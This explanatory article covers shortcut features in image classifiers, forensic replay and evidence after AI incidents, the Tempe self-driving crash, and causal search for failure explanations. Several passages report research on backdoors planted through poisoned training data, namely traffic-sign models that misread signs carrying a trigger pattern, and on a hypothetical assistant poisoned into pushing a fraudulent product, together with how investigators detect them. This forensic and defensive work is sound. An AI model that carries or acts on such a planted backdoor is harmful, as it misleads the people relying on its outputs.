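# Explaining Model Failures After an Incident and Detecting Shortcut Features in Vision Models

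## What a shortcut is and why a good test score hides it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Its developers give a neural network many labelled examples instead of writing the rule that connects pictures to labels themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Because the procedure measures only this match, the network may learn a different rule from the one the developers had in mind. Researchers use explanation tools to find such differences, either after a system has failed or before anyone relies on it.

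In the standard example, a network that labels cows correctly in ordinary photographs can fail when the cow stands on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so a network that detects grass gets most of those pictures right. Networks also make the reverse error, labeling an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects failures of this kind from across machine learning and proposes a common vocabulary for them.

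A shortcut, or shortcut feature, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. The intended feature is the evidence that the designers wanted the model to use, here the shape of the animal. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two by how they perform: a shortcut rule does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically, while the intended rule does well on both. People have to judge which rule is the intended one, and this is not always easy. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although their performance drops much less than a model's when those surroundings are missing.

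A model that gives right answers by relying on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small changes in his questioner's posture. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. A well-known image model similarly recognised horse photographs by a copyright tag.

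An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did. People often look for the cause with a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Such an explanation is faithful if it shows what the model relies on. An explanation can look sensible and still be unfaithful, as when an image highlights the cow but the network used the grass.

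### The hospital tag in numbers

Suppose a hospital tests a model on X-rays from 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. The hospital's equipment adds a small tag to 95% of the sick patients' images and 5% of the healthy patients' images. The model ignores the lungs and labels an image "sick" whenever it detects a tag.

| Group | Patients | Model's answer | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
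| Sick, with tag | 475 | sick | 475 | 100% |
| Sick, no tag | 25 | healthy | 0 | 0% |
| Healthy, with tag | 25 | sick | 0 | 0% |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | healthy | 475 | 100% |

The average accuracy is (475 + 475) / 1,000, or 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is one combination of label and shortcut. Here it is 0%.

The gap arises because average accuracy weights each group by its size. If group g contains n_g of the n patients and the model has accuracy a_g on it, then average accuracy is the sum of (n_g / n) × a_g, and worst-group accuracy is the smallest a_g. The two groups that contradict the tag together contain 5% of the patients, so getting every one of them wrong can lower the average by at most five points. A second model that relied on the lungs and was right 90% of the time in every group would score 90% on both measures, and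 anyone choosing by average accuracy would reject it in favour of the model that relies on the tag.

At a hospital that uses no tags, the tag reader labels every patient healthy. If one patient in ten there is sick, its average accuracy is still 90%, even though it misses every case of the disease.

Reporting worst-group accuracy can help only if somebody knows about the tag and records whether each image has it. The small groups must also contain enough patients. A test set of 100 patients with the same proportions would contain two or three sick patients without a tag, too few to measure accuracy reliably. Delzer and Bender (2026) ran into this problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* when they compared methods for correcting such models. Their validation data had so few minority cases that choosing between versions of a model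 became unreliable.

### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose the shortcut

Developers usually split one pool of images at random into three parts. They train the model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions of the model, and keep the third for the final test. This helps catch a model that has only memorised its training images, but not one that relies on the tag, because the tag accompanies the disease at about the same rate in all three parts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) calls validation accuracy a poor indicator of true accuracy for this reason.

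Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures with the same arrangement, so a score on such pictures can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing because it had learned to go by position.

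A larger experiment used a cue that people can hardly see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and assigned each class of object one of 22 settings of JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files. They then varied how often images received their class's setting rather than a random one. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link. On the original test images, weak links did little harm, but strong ones lowered accuracy markedly. A developer who tested only on images with the link would have concluded that the models were improving.

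The planted cue exaggerates a kind of association that already exists in ordinary datasets. Stojnić and colleagues measured a weak association between compression and object class in unmodified ImageNet. In a huge collection of captioned web images, they also found that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A person looking through the photographs would not notice either cue.

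### Why training favours the easier cue

Shortcuts matter more because neural networks often don't use every cue available to them. Simplicity bias is their tendency to settle on simple rules when more complex ones would also fit the data.

Shah and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut in a 2020 experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Each training image combined either a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The digit and the vehicle each predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the digit. Swapping the vehicle for another did not change their answers. Larger networks, and several networks voting together, behaved the same way.

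In that experiment, ignoring the vehicle did not make the networks less accurate during training. Networks can prefer an easy cue even when a harder one would make them more accurate. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on images of textures relied on a few broad, smooth patterns of light and dark, although the fine detail predicted the label better. It connects this to an effect called gradient starvation. Training changes a network in proportion to its remaining errors, so once an easy cue has removed most of them, there is little pressure to learn anything harder. In the hospital example, a network that has learned the tag is wrong about only 50 patients in 1,000. Delzer and Bender point out that a network can memorise a group this small, which leaves no training errors to push it towards using the lungs.

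Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when a network should learn the harder cue. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus corrections wherever the rule is wrong. If the rule about the tag errs on 5% of images, it needs about 0.29 bits of correction per image. Suppose a perfect rule about lungs takes 10,000 more bits to write down, a figure invented for illustration. The lung rule then gives the shorter description only after some 35,000 images. If the tag matched the disease without exception, the tag rule would need no corrections and would remain shorter however many images the hospital collected. Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved from simple to complex features in the order their theory predicts, though on a partly artificial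 benchmark.

It is less clear how far simplicity itself is to blame. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour the most frequent patterns in the data, and that these merely happen to be simple. The bias towards simplicity is also useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews research that credits it with much of neural networks' ability to handle new images, and argues that its role differs between image tasks. The outcome of the digit experiment is not inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks do respond to the vehicle when the top-ranked components of what they have learned are taken as their main features. Which features are easy to learn also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network,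 which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons.

### Large pretrained models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models trained on billions of varied images still learn shortcuts, even though few cues hold across the whole internet. This evidence covers only the models that researchers have been able to test.

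The broadest survey, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 vision-language models, which learn from captioned images to match pictures with text and can then classify pictures without further training. In one benchmark, the models classify cars as city or country types. Each car is pasted onto a city or country background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The images fall into eight groups, one for each combination of car type, background and object type, and in some groups the car doesn't match its surroundings. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 83.0% and 83.1%, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4% respectively on the cars, where random guessing would average 50%.

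Across the 194 models, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.05 with accuracy for the worst group on the car benchmark. For the amount of training data, the worst-group correlation was 0.41. Larger models did improve on cars in their expected surroundings, so Sarridis and colleagues suggest that added size mostly helps a model exploit context. The average for a filtered training set was about 25 points higher than for an unfiltered one of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering, but the two averages come from different sets of models, so some of the gap may have other causes.

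Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer that the weather is rainy when an image shows a person holding an umbrella in visible sunshine. The researchers collected 124 such cases from existing benchmarks and generated ten new images for each. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary benchmark questions correctly, but only 50% of those about the generated images and 29% of the original 124, where guessing would have scored 41%. The 29% overstates the problem because the researchers built the collection from questions that another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had already got wrong. The 50% on the generated images is a fairer measure, though still a poor score.

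*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that Clever Hans effects are also widespread in models trained without labels, which many later systems build on. Sarridis and colleagues tested only public models with at most 3.6 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues compared only systems from 2025 or earlier, so it is still unclear how strongly the leading commercial models of late 2026 depend on shortcuts.

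### Investigating a failure and auditing a model

An investigator starts with a particular input, a wrong output and perhaps an injured person, and tries to find what in that input, or in the model's training, produced the output. An auditor examines a model that has not yet failed, to learn which shortcuts it might contain. Sometimes the shortcut is known, meaning the auditor already suspects a particular cue, such as the hospital tag, and can test for it directly by adding or removing it. With an unknown shortcut, the auditor has to find the cue first, and it is much harder to say when the search is complete.

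*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a model without first choosing a feature to suspect. A vision-language model ranks a collection of images by how well they fit a search term. A second model writes captions, from which the method extracts the things each image contains. The method then subtracts each thing's frequency in the whole collection from its frequency among the top-ranked images. In a search of face photographs for "good", one model ranked smiling faces disproportionately high. In the same model's top results for "person", the share of images captioned "Asian woman" was almost 19 percentage points higher than in the whole collection.

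Parent and colleagues prove that errors in the captions need not spoil the result. If the captioner mentions an object in a fraction α of the images that contain it and in a fraction β of those that do not, the measured difference is on average (α − β) times the true one, so it has the right sign as long as α exceeds β. The proof assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on top-ranked images and on the rest, which may not hold in practice. As a check, the researchers repeated the search for "person" on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction. Somebody still has to decide whether an association has a valid connection to the task and whether it would ever cause an error.

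The investigator knows that something went wrong, but the cause may not be a shortcut. A dirty lens, a type of object missing from the training data, a wrong label or a fault in the software around the model can all lead to the same wrong output. Yang and colleagues' selection procedure gives a rough idea of how few errors may be traced to a shortcut. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. When asked to review these errors, GPT-4o attributed 1,717 to a shortcut, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. The researchers then generated images with and without the suspected cue and kept the 124 cases, about 1% of the errors, in which the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more. The true share is probably higher, since the filter was strict and its first stage relied on a model's judgement of its own mistakes. These errors were also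 wrong answers on a benchmark, not incidents. Still, an investigator who starts by assuming a shortcut can easily end up with a plausible but wrong explanation.

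## Evidence after an incident: logs, model copies and replay

To explain a failure, an investigator needs the model that failed and the input it received. Both can be lost quickly, for example when a car downloads a software update, a hospital keeps only a compressed copy of an X-ray, or a supplier replaces its model without telling anyone. An explanation method will still produce an answer from whatever remains, but that answer may describe a different model or image.

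### What a replay needs

Replay means running the same model version again on the recorded inputs of an incident. A short formula shows what the investigator has to keep. Let x be the raw sensor input and p the preprocessing that crops, resizes and rescales it. Let θ stand for the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusted, and s for everything else that affects the result, such as settings, random numbers and whatever the system remembers from earlier frames. The output y is then

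y = f(p(x); θ, s)

If the replayed output matches the logged one, the investigator probably has all four pieces. If it doesn't, at least one is missing or wrong, and any explanation of the replayed decision describes a different decision from the one the model made during the incident. A matching label is weak evidence, because a model with two possible labels will often match by chance. Comparing the exact scores for every label is a stricter test.

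Investigators can easily overlook preprocessing. If the system running the X-ray model from the earlier example crops the margins of each image, the network never receives a tag in the corner. An investigator who feeds it the uncropped file may still conclude that the tag caused the error. Copying can also remove a cue. Stojnić and colleagues showed that networks can learn to use JPEG compression settings that people cannot see. An evidence copy saved at a different setting may therefore no longer produce the failure.

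Intermediate outputs show where in a larger system the error arose. A self-driving car, for example, detects objects, labels them, predicts their movement and plans a route. If the labels were right but the planner did not use them, investigators have no reason to ask which pixels the vision network relied on.

Some systems give different answers to the same input, so one replay without the failure proves little. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, an investigator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what a replay may depend on, including the model version, preprocessing, settings, random seed and any updates by the provider. An image classifier with fixed weights usually gives more repeatable results. But software that tracks objects across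 frames also depends on what it computed earlier, so the recording has to start well before the error.

Replay has another difficulty in driving systems, because the recorded frames show the road only from the path the car took. If the replayed software brakes earlier than the original did, the next frame shows the wrong view, and the investigator needs a simulator from that point on. Up to that point, the investigator can also experiment with the replay, for example by removing an object from the recorded scene to see whether the failure persists.

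### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers:

| Order | Evidence | Why an investigator may lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Graphics processor memory, including the network's intermediate results | The next request may overwrite it |
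| 2 | The complete input as the model received it | It usually goes with the request unless the system logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic in transit | Someone must be capturing it at the time |
| 4 | Working memory of the host computer | It changes while the system runs, and tools for reading it are immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests and outputs | Often nobody switched them on |
| 6 | Document stores that the model searches | Their contents change |
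| 7 | Records of an AI agent's actions | Not every system keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights | Stable, but the developer usually holds them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The most stable, and often the hardest to obtain |

The order suits systems built on language models, but an image classifier may have nothing in layers 6 and 7. For a classifier, the equivalent of layer 2 is the preprocessed image. Storing that image for every frame takes a lot of space, so a developer may keep it only around unusual events such as hard braking. The images from an incident will then be missing if the system did not react to the danger at all.

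Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the developer usually keeps the evidence that lasts longest and often explains the most. The evidence closest to the event survives only if somebody arranged in advance to record it. An outside investigator may therefore be unable to get the developer's evidence and may find that nobody recorded the rest.

Investigators use a cryptographic hash to detect changes to a file. The hash is a short code, computed from the file's contents, that changes if anyone alters a single pixel or weight. It can prove that a file has stayed the same since the hash was computed, but not that the car or hospital was running that version at the time of the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed output and the exact model and settings that produced it. In a simple form, the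 system would write a hash of its weights and settings into every log entry. They regard attestation as a missing capability, and its absence matters most to people who can access a model only through a supplier's online service.

### What each level of access permits

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide investigations by what the investigator can obtain. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. An investigator with grey-box access has the logs, inputs and settings of the deployed system but not the weights. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. For an image model, these levels permit roughly the following explanation methods:

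| Access | Methods it permits |
|---|---|
| White-box | Heatmaps computed from the network's internal calculations; inspection of its internal features; influence functions, which estimate how training images affected a decision; every method below |
| Grey-box | Comparison of logs from different stages; replay through the parts of the system within reach; grouping of recorded failures; every method below |
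| Black-box | Tests with altered images; heatmaps made by covering parts of an image and recording how the output changes; a surrogate, meaning a second model trained to imitate the first |

Even the black-box methods need a system that still answers queries. A regulator with only a written record of past outputs can look for patterns in it but cannot test how the system responds to an altered image.

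To illustrate the difference, Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour to malicious examples in the training data and reports this with high confidence. The firm can replay the parts it controls, and establishes with medium confidence that a suspicious entry in its document store is not enough on its own to cause the behaviour. An outside regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it, partly because the developer has since updated the model.

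The case is hypothetical, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has evaluated their procedure on a collection of real investigations. Access is also rarely so neat, since an investigator may get the weights without the training data. More access does not always give a better answer. If a failure disappears in replay whenever one object is removed from the scene, that is direct evidence that the failure depended on the object, whereas a heatmap computed from the weights only estimates that dependence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such internal techniques as indicators, not proof of a cause, because they are approximate and sensitive to assumptions.

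### Recovering a model from memory

Sometimes the developer will not hand over the model, or the developer's stored copy no longer matches the one in use. Some systems keep learning after installation, so each device develops its own weights. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reconstructs the model in use from a memory image, a copy of everything in a running computer's memory.

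The tool searches the list that a Python program keeps of its own objects for one with the structure of a neural network, then reads the name and shape of each layer. The weights are harder to find because the graphics processor stores them as long, unlabelled runs of numbers. The tool follows addresses in the main memory to find where each layer's numbers begin, and uses the layer's shape to calculate where they end. It ignores blocks that the program has released but not yet overwritten. Finally, it creates an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and fills in the recovered weights.

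Oygenblik and colleagues tested the tool on 30 models, covering five network types in three versions each of the two main programming frameworks. The largest model had about 95 million weights. The tool recovered every weight, and each rebuilt model had the same test accuracy as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. The tool also worked on models that were still being trained when the researchers copied the memory.

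To show how having the weights helps, the researchers simulated an investigation of a car that had misread a traffic sign. They trained 24 sign-reading models on data that included a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer. There was one model for each combination of four patterns, two networks and three amounts of malicious data. A black-box test took about two days per model and found none of the backdoors. A white-box test on the recovered models took about an hour and a half each, plus the recovery time. It flagged the right sign class in all 24 cases but also raised four false alarms.

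A backdoor resembles a deliberately planted shortcut, but this result may not carry over to ordinary shortcuts. The white-box test searches for an unusually small change that pushes images into one class. That suits a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a sign, but a shortcut such as the grass behind a cow can cover much of the picture. Oygenblik and colleagues also compared only one white-box test with one black-box test, so a better black-box test might narrow the gap.

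Investigators can take a memory image only while the computer is still running. The researchers copied the memory within two minutes of the model's last test, but a crash may cut the power and erase it. Protected hardware can also block copying. When Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the recovery of graphics processor memory largely aspirational, they mean mainly the intermediate results of a single decision. Weights stay in memory while the program runs, but each new input image overwrites the intermediate results for the previous one. The tool can therefore restore the failed model but usually not the calculation that produced the error.

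Recovered weights may not be enough to run a model again, because many companies add their own code to a public model and the weights can't be used without it. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev et al., 2026) extended the approach to also recover this code. Its tool, ZEN, compares the recovered model with a library of public ones, picks the closest match and adds the missing pieces to it. In an example with a drone's vision system, ZEN found 59,054 functions in memory and narrowed them to the 342 that belonged to the model. It identified the model as a modified version of YOLOv5, a public object detector. Across 21 models, ZEN chose the correct public model every time.

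### What the logs explained in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software's behaviour.

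The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software used an object's label and recent positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects it labelled "other" and assumed they would stay where they were.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | First detection, with no earlier positions to use |
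| Between 5.6 and 1.5 seconds | Other, vehicle, other, bicycle, with several switches | Either standing still or continuing along the next lane, so not in the car's way |
| 1.5 seconds | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; the software dropped the steering plan |
| 0.2 seconds | Bicycle | The software sounded an alert as it began a controlled slowdown |

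A single position gives neither speed nor direction. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the crash, adds that Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they were known to behave erratically. Volvo's own emergency braking was also off whenever the computer was driving.

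At about 43 miles per hour, or 19 metres per second, the car was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her. The NTSB recorded that the road was dry, and if hard braking slows a car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needed roughly 26 metres to stop. It therefore had enough room to stop when it first detected her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 23 metres away, so immediate full braking would have greatly reduced the speed of the collision but probably not prevented it.

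The investigators reached this account from recorded outputs and design documents, without needing a heatmap or an inspection of the network's internals. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, lists 30 items related to the AI system in the NTSB's public file on the crash. Of these, 26 were documents such as policies, technical descriptions and audits, and the other four were records of what the system received or produced. The list does not include the model's weights or its training data.

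The documents also showed why nobody stepped in. Fortune (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device and that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The logs record that the software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but not which features of a woman pushing a bicycle at night led it to do so. An explanation method might help identify those features, but it could also mislead. The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and she was crossing away from a crosswalk, so an investigator with only the images and outputs might suspect that the network had learned to use crosswalks as a shortcut for recognising pedestrians. The NTSB instead attributed the failure to the design, which made no allowance for pedestrians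 who cross elsewhere. The developers' documents revealed that they had built in this assumption.

Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. By the calculation above, that would have left ample room to stop. But this is Uber's own claim, and even if it is right, it doesn't show which of the old faults caused the crash, because Uber had made extensive changes by then. To find out, an investigator would have to change one thing at a time in the old software, for instance by keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

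In some incidents, part of the decision happens outside the model. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a self-driving Waymo car asked a remote worker about a school bus, and the worker gave the wrong answer. Replaying the car's vision model cannot reproduce that mistake. The investigator needs the question the worker saw, the accompanying video, how long the worker had to respond, and the answer. With those records, the investigator can examine whether the worker misjudged a clear picture or had too little to go on, and why the car acted on the reply. A heatmap might show why the car was unsure about the bus, which matters for preventing similar questions, but it would not explain the worker's mistake.

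### Whether explanations count as evidence

Staeves and colleagues write that nobody has yet evaluated explanation methods for forensic use. Most of the methods need suitable input data, which an investigator may not have, and their results are hard to defend in court because they have no known margin of error. Staeves and colleagues therefore advise starting with ordinary documents, test results and version histories, and often examining the model itself only as a last resort. The Tempe investigation fits this advice, but it is also the only case on which they tested their catalogue.

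In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from the perspective of insurers, who must decide whether a policy covers a loss. They want investigators to reconstruct the incident from logs, look for causes in both the system and its surroundings, and examine the organisation's decisions. They think inspecting a model's internals is unlikely to be practical in the near term, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and model providers have trade secrets and security to protect.

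Their report covers AI agents built on large models from a few companies. A hospital supplier or carmaker that trained its own vision network has less of an access problem, but the same doubts about reliability apply.

Oygenblik and colleagues expect much more from examining the model. In their hypothetical crash, an investigator recovers the car's neural network, finds the pattern that triggers its backdoor and matches it to a mark on a sign near the scene. She then testifies that the pattern makes the car misread signs 98.1% of the time. Without the model, they argue, she would have no evidence that the backdoor existed.

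Part of this disagreement comes from treating all explanations alike. The investigator's claim about the sign is a prediction that anyone with the model can test. If an expert adds the pattern to 100 new photographs of signs and the model misreads 98, the true error rate probably lies between about 93% and 99%. This gives a court the margin of error that Staeves and colleagues find missing, at least for similar photographs. Experts can't calculate a comparable number for a heatmap that highlights the same mark, because there is no independent record of what the network actually used. An explanation method can therefore help suggest a cause, even if the case later rests on a replay that tests it.

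In the imagined case, such a test would show only that the model can fail in this way. To show that it did so on the day of the crash, the investigator needs the frames that the car recorded and a replay in which the error disappears when only the mark is removed.

The standard of evidence also depends on who needs the explanation. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so the agency can investigate to prevent future accidents without also deciding who should pay. A plausible account of the cause may justify a safety recommendation or more tests long before it would satisfy a court. Legal risk can also make it harder to learn from incidents. Trout and colleagues warn that companies sometimes suppress the findings of their own investigations because these could be used as evidence of negligence, and say this has already happened in cyber insurance.

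### What EU law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 73 requires the provider of such a system to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

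Other articles of the Act help preserve evidence for an investigation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to trace how the systems functioned. Article 18 covers technical documentation, and Article 19 covers keeping logs. However, Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act does not define a way to prove which model version produced a given output.

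Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so its reporting duty probably follows the same dates.

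## Finding which parts of a scene caused the failure

Once a replay reproduces a failure, an investigator with only black-box access can change the recorded scene and run the system again. If a car still crashes after the investigator deletes a parked van, the crash did not depend on the van alone.

These tests are based on actual causality, the study of why one particular event happened rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. The simplest test for it is the but-for test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when more causes are present than were needed to produce the event. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match alone would have started the fire. Removing only one match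 would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test neither arsonist caused it. Actual causality also allows for changing several things together. Removing both matches would have prevented the fire, so each match counts as a cause.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

A developer may want to reproduce a rare failure to collect more examples, or to know what would have to change to avoid it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that these aims need different explanations. They use a simulated car that must drive along a track without hitting obstacles.

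Let E be the set of obstacles in the recorded scene. For any subset S of E, let F(S) = 1 if the car fails in the same way as it originally did when it runs on a track containing only the obstacles in S, and F(S) = 0 otherwise.

- **Sufficient explanation:** a set S with F(S) = 1, such that F = 0 for every strict subset of S.
- **Necessary explanation:** a set N such that F(E without N) = 0, while removing any strict subset of N leaves F = 1.

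The investigator finds a sufficient explanation by starting from an empty track and looking for a minimal group of obstacles that brings the crash back. A developer can then keep that group, vary everything else and look for more crashes of the same kind. The investigator finds a necessary explanation by starting from the full scene and looking for a minimal group whose removal makes the crash disappear. A minimal group has no superfluous members, but it isn't always the smallest one possible, so one scene can have several explanations of different sizes.

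In Yaacov and colleagues' example, the car hits obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Does the original crash happen? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 1 and 3 correspond to the two matches. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain and are enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation, although those two obstacles could not cause the crash by themselves.

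Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but only because obstacle 6 is what the car hit. Similarly, removing Elaine Herzberg from the Tempe recording would remove the collision without explaining it. Yaacov and colleagues therefore keep the struck obstacle in place during their tests.

An investigator cannot always work out the necessary explanations from the sufficient ones by removing at least one obstacle from each sufficient set. That would work if extra obstacles never prevented a crash, but an obstacle can also divert the car from danger. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows a scene whose only sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}. Removing obstacle 0 prevents the crash even though 7, 8 and 9 remain, presumably because the other obstacles then send the car along a different path.

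The definitions also depend on what counts as failing "in the same way". In these experiments, the car has to crash at or near the same obstacle. Elimelech and colleagues chose this rule because removing one obstacle can move the crash to another part of the track, and the remaining obstacles would then seem to explain a crash they had not caused. But under this rule, a set of obstacles can be a necessary explanation even if the car hits something else once the set is removed, so anyone planning a repair has to check that the altered run is safe.

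### Ranking obstacles by responsibility

Nineteen obstacles have 2^19, or 524,288, possible subsets, and each test requires a simulated drive. To decide which subsets to test first, Yaacov and colleagues estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

responsibility of v = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains v)

The responsibility of v is 0 if no necessary explanation contains v. An obstacle whose removal is enough on its own has responsibility 1. Obstacle 3 has responsibility 1/2 if the smallest necessary explanation containing it is {1, 3}.

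Exact values would require the same huge search, so the algorithm estimates them from a sample:

1. Replay the crash and list the obstacles that the car observed and that an investigator is allowed to change. An obstacle beyond the crash site that the car never saw cannot have contributed.
2. Make random changes to these obstacles, 50 times in the main experiments, and run the simulator after each.
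3. Keep each set of changed obstacles that made the original crash disappear. Discard any set that contains a smaller one from the list. If {1, 3} and {1, 3, 8} both worked, for example, discard {1, 3, 8}.
4. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest remaining set that contains it.
5. Rank the obstacles by this estimate. Remove the highest-ranked one, then the top two, and so on until the crash disappears.
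6. Test the subsets of this removed group to find the smallest whose removal still prevents the crash.

The result is a valid necessary explanation even if the estimates are poor, as long as the car would not crash on an empty track. A poor ranking only makes the search longer. If step 5 has to remove ten obstacles before the crash disappears, step 6 has to check up to 1,024 subsets.

Elimelech and colleagues had this problem in their earlier search for sufficient explanations. With 15 obstacles and 100 sample runs, the guided search took a median of 1,261 runs, more than the 1,152 for an exhaustive search. With 200 sample runs, the ranking improved and the median total fell to 399.

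### How much the search saves

Yaacov and colleagues tested the search for necessary explanations in two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more demanding MetaDrive. They used 12 track configurations in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, with 100 failures for each. The scenes contained 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed. The exhaustive search tried single obstacles first, then pairs, and so on, stopping at the first set that worked.

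| Track and number of obstacles | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, long narrow segmented track, 18 | 447 | 97 | 78% |
| LiteRacer, short narrow segmented track, 19 | 3,169 | 2,305 | 27% |
| MetaDrive, mixed track, 16 | 1,050 | 759 | 28% |
| MetaDrive, curved track, 19 | 340 | 324 | 5% |

The guided search needed fewer runs in every setting. It cut the number of runs by 22% to 78% in LiteRacer, the simpler simulator, and by 5% to 28% in MetaDrive.

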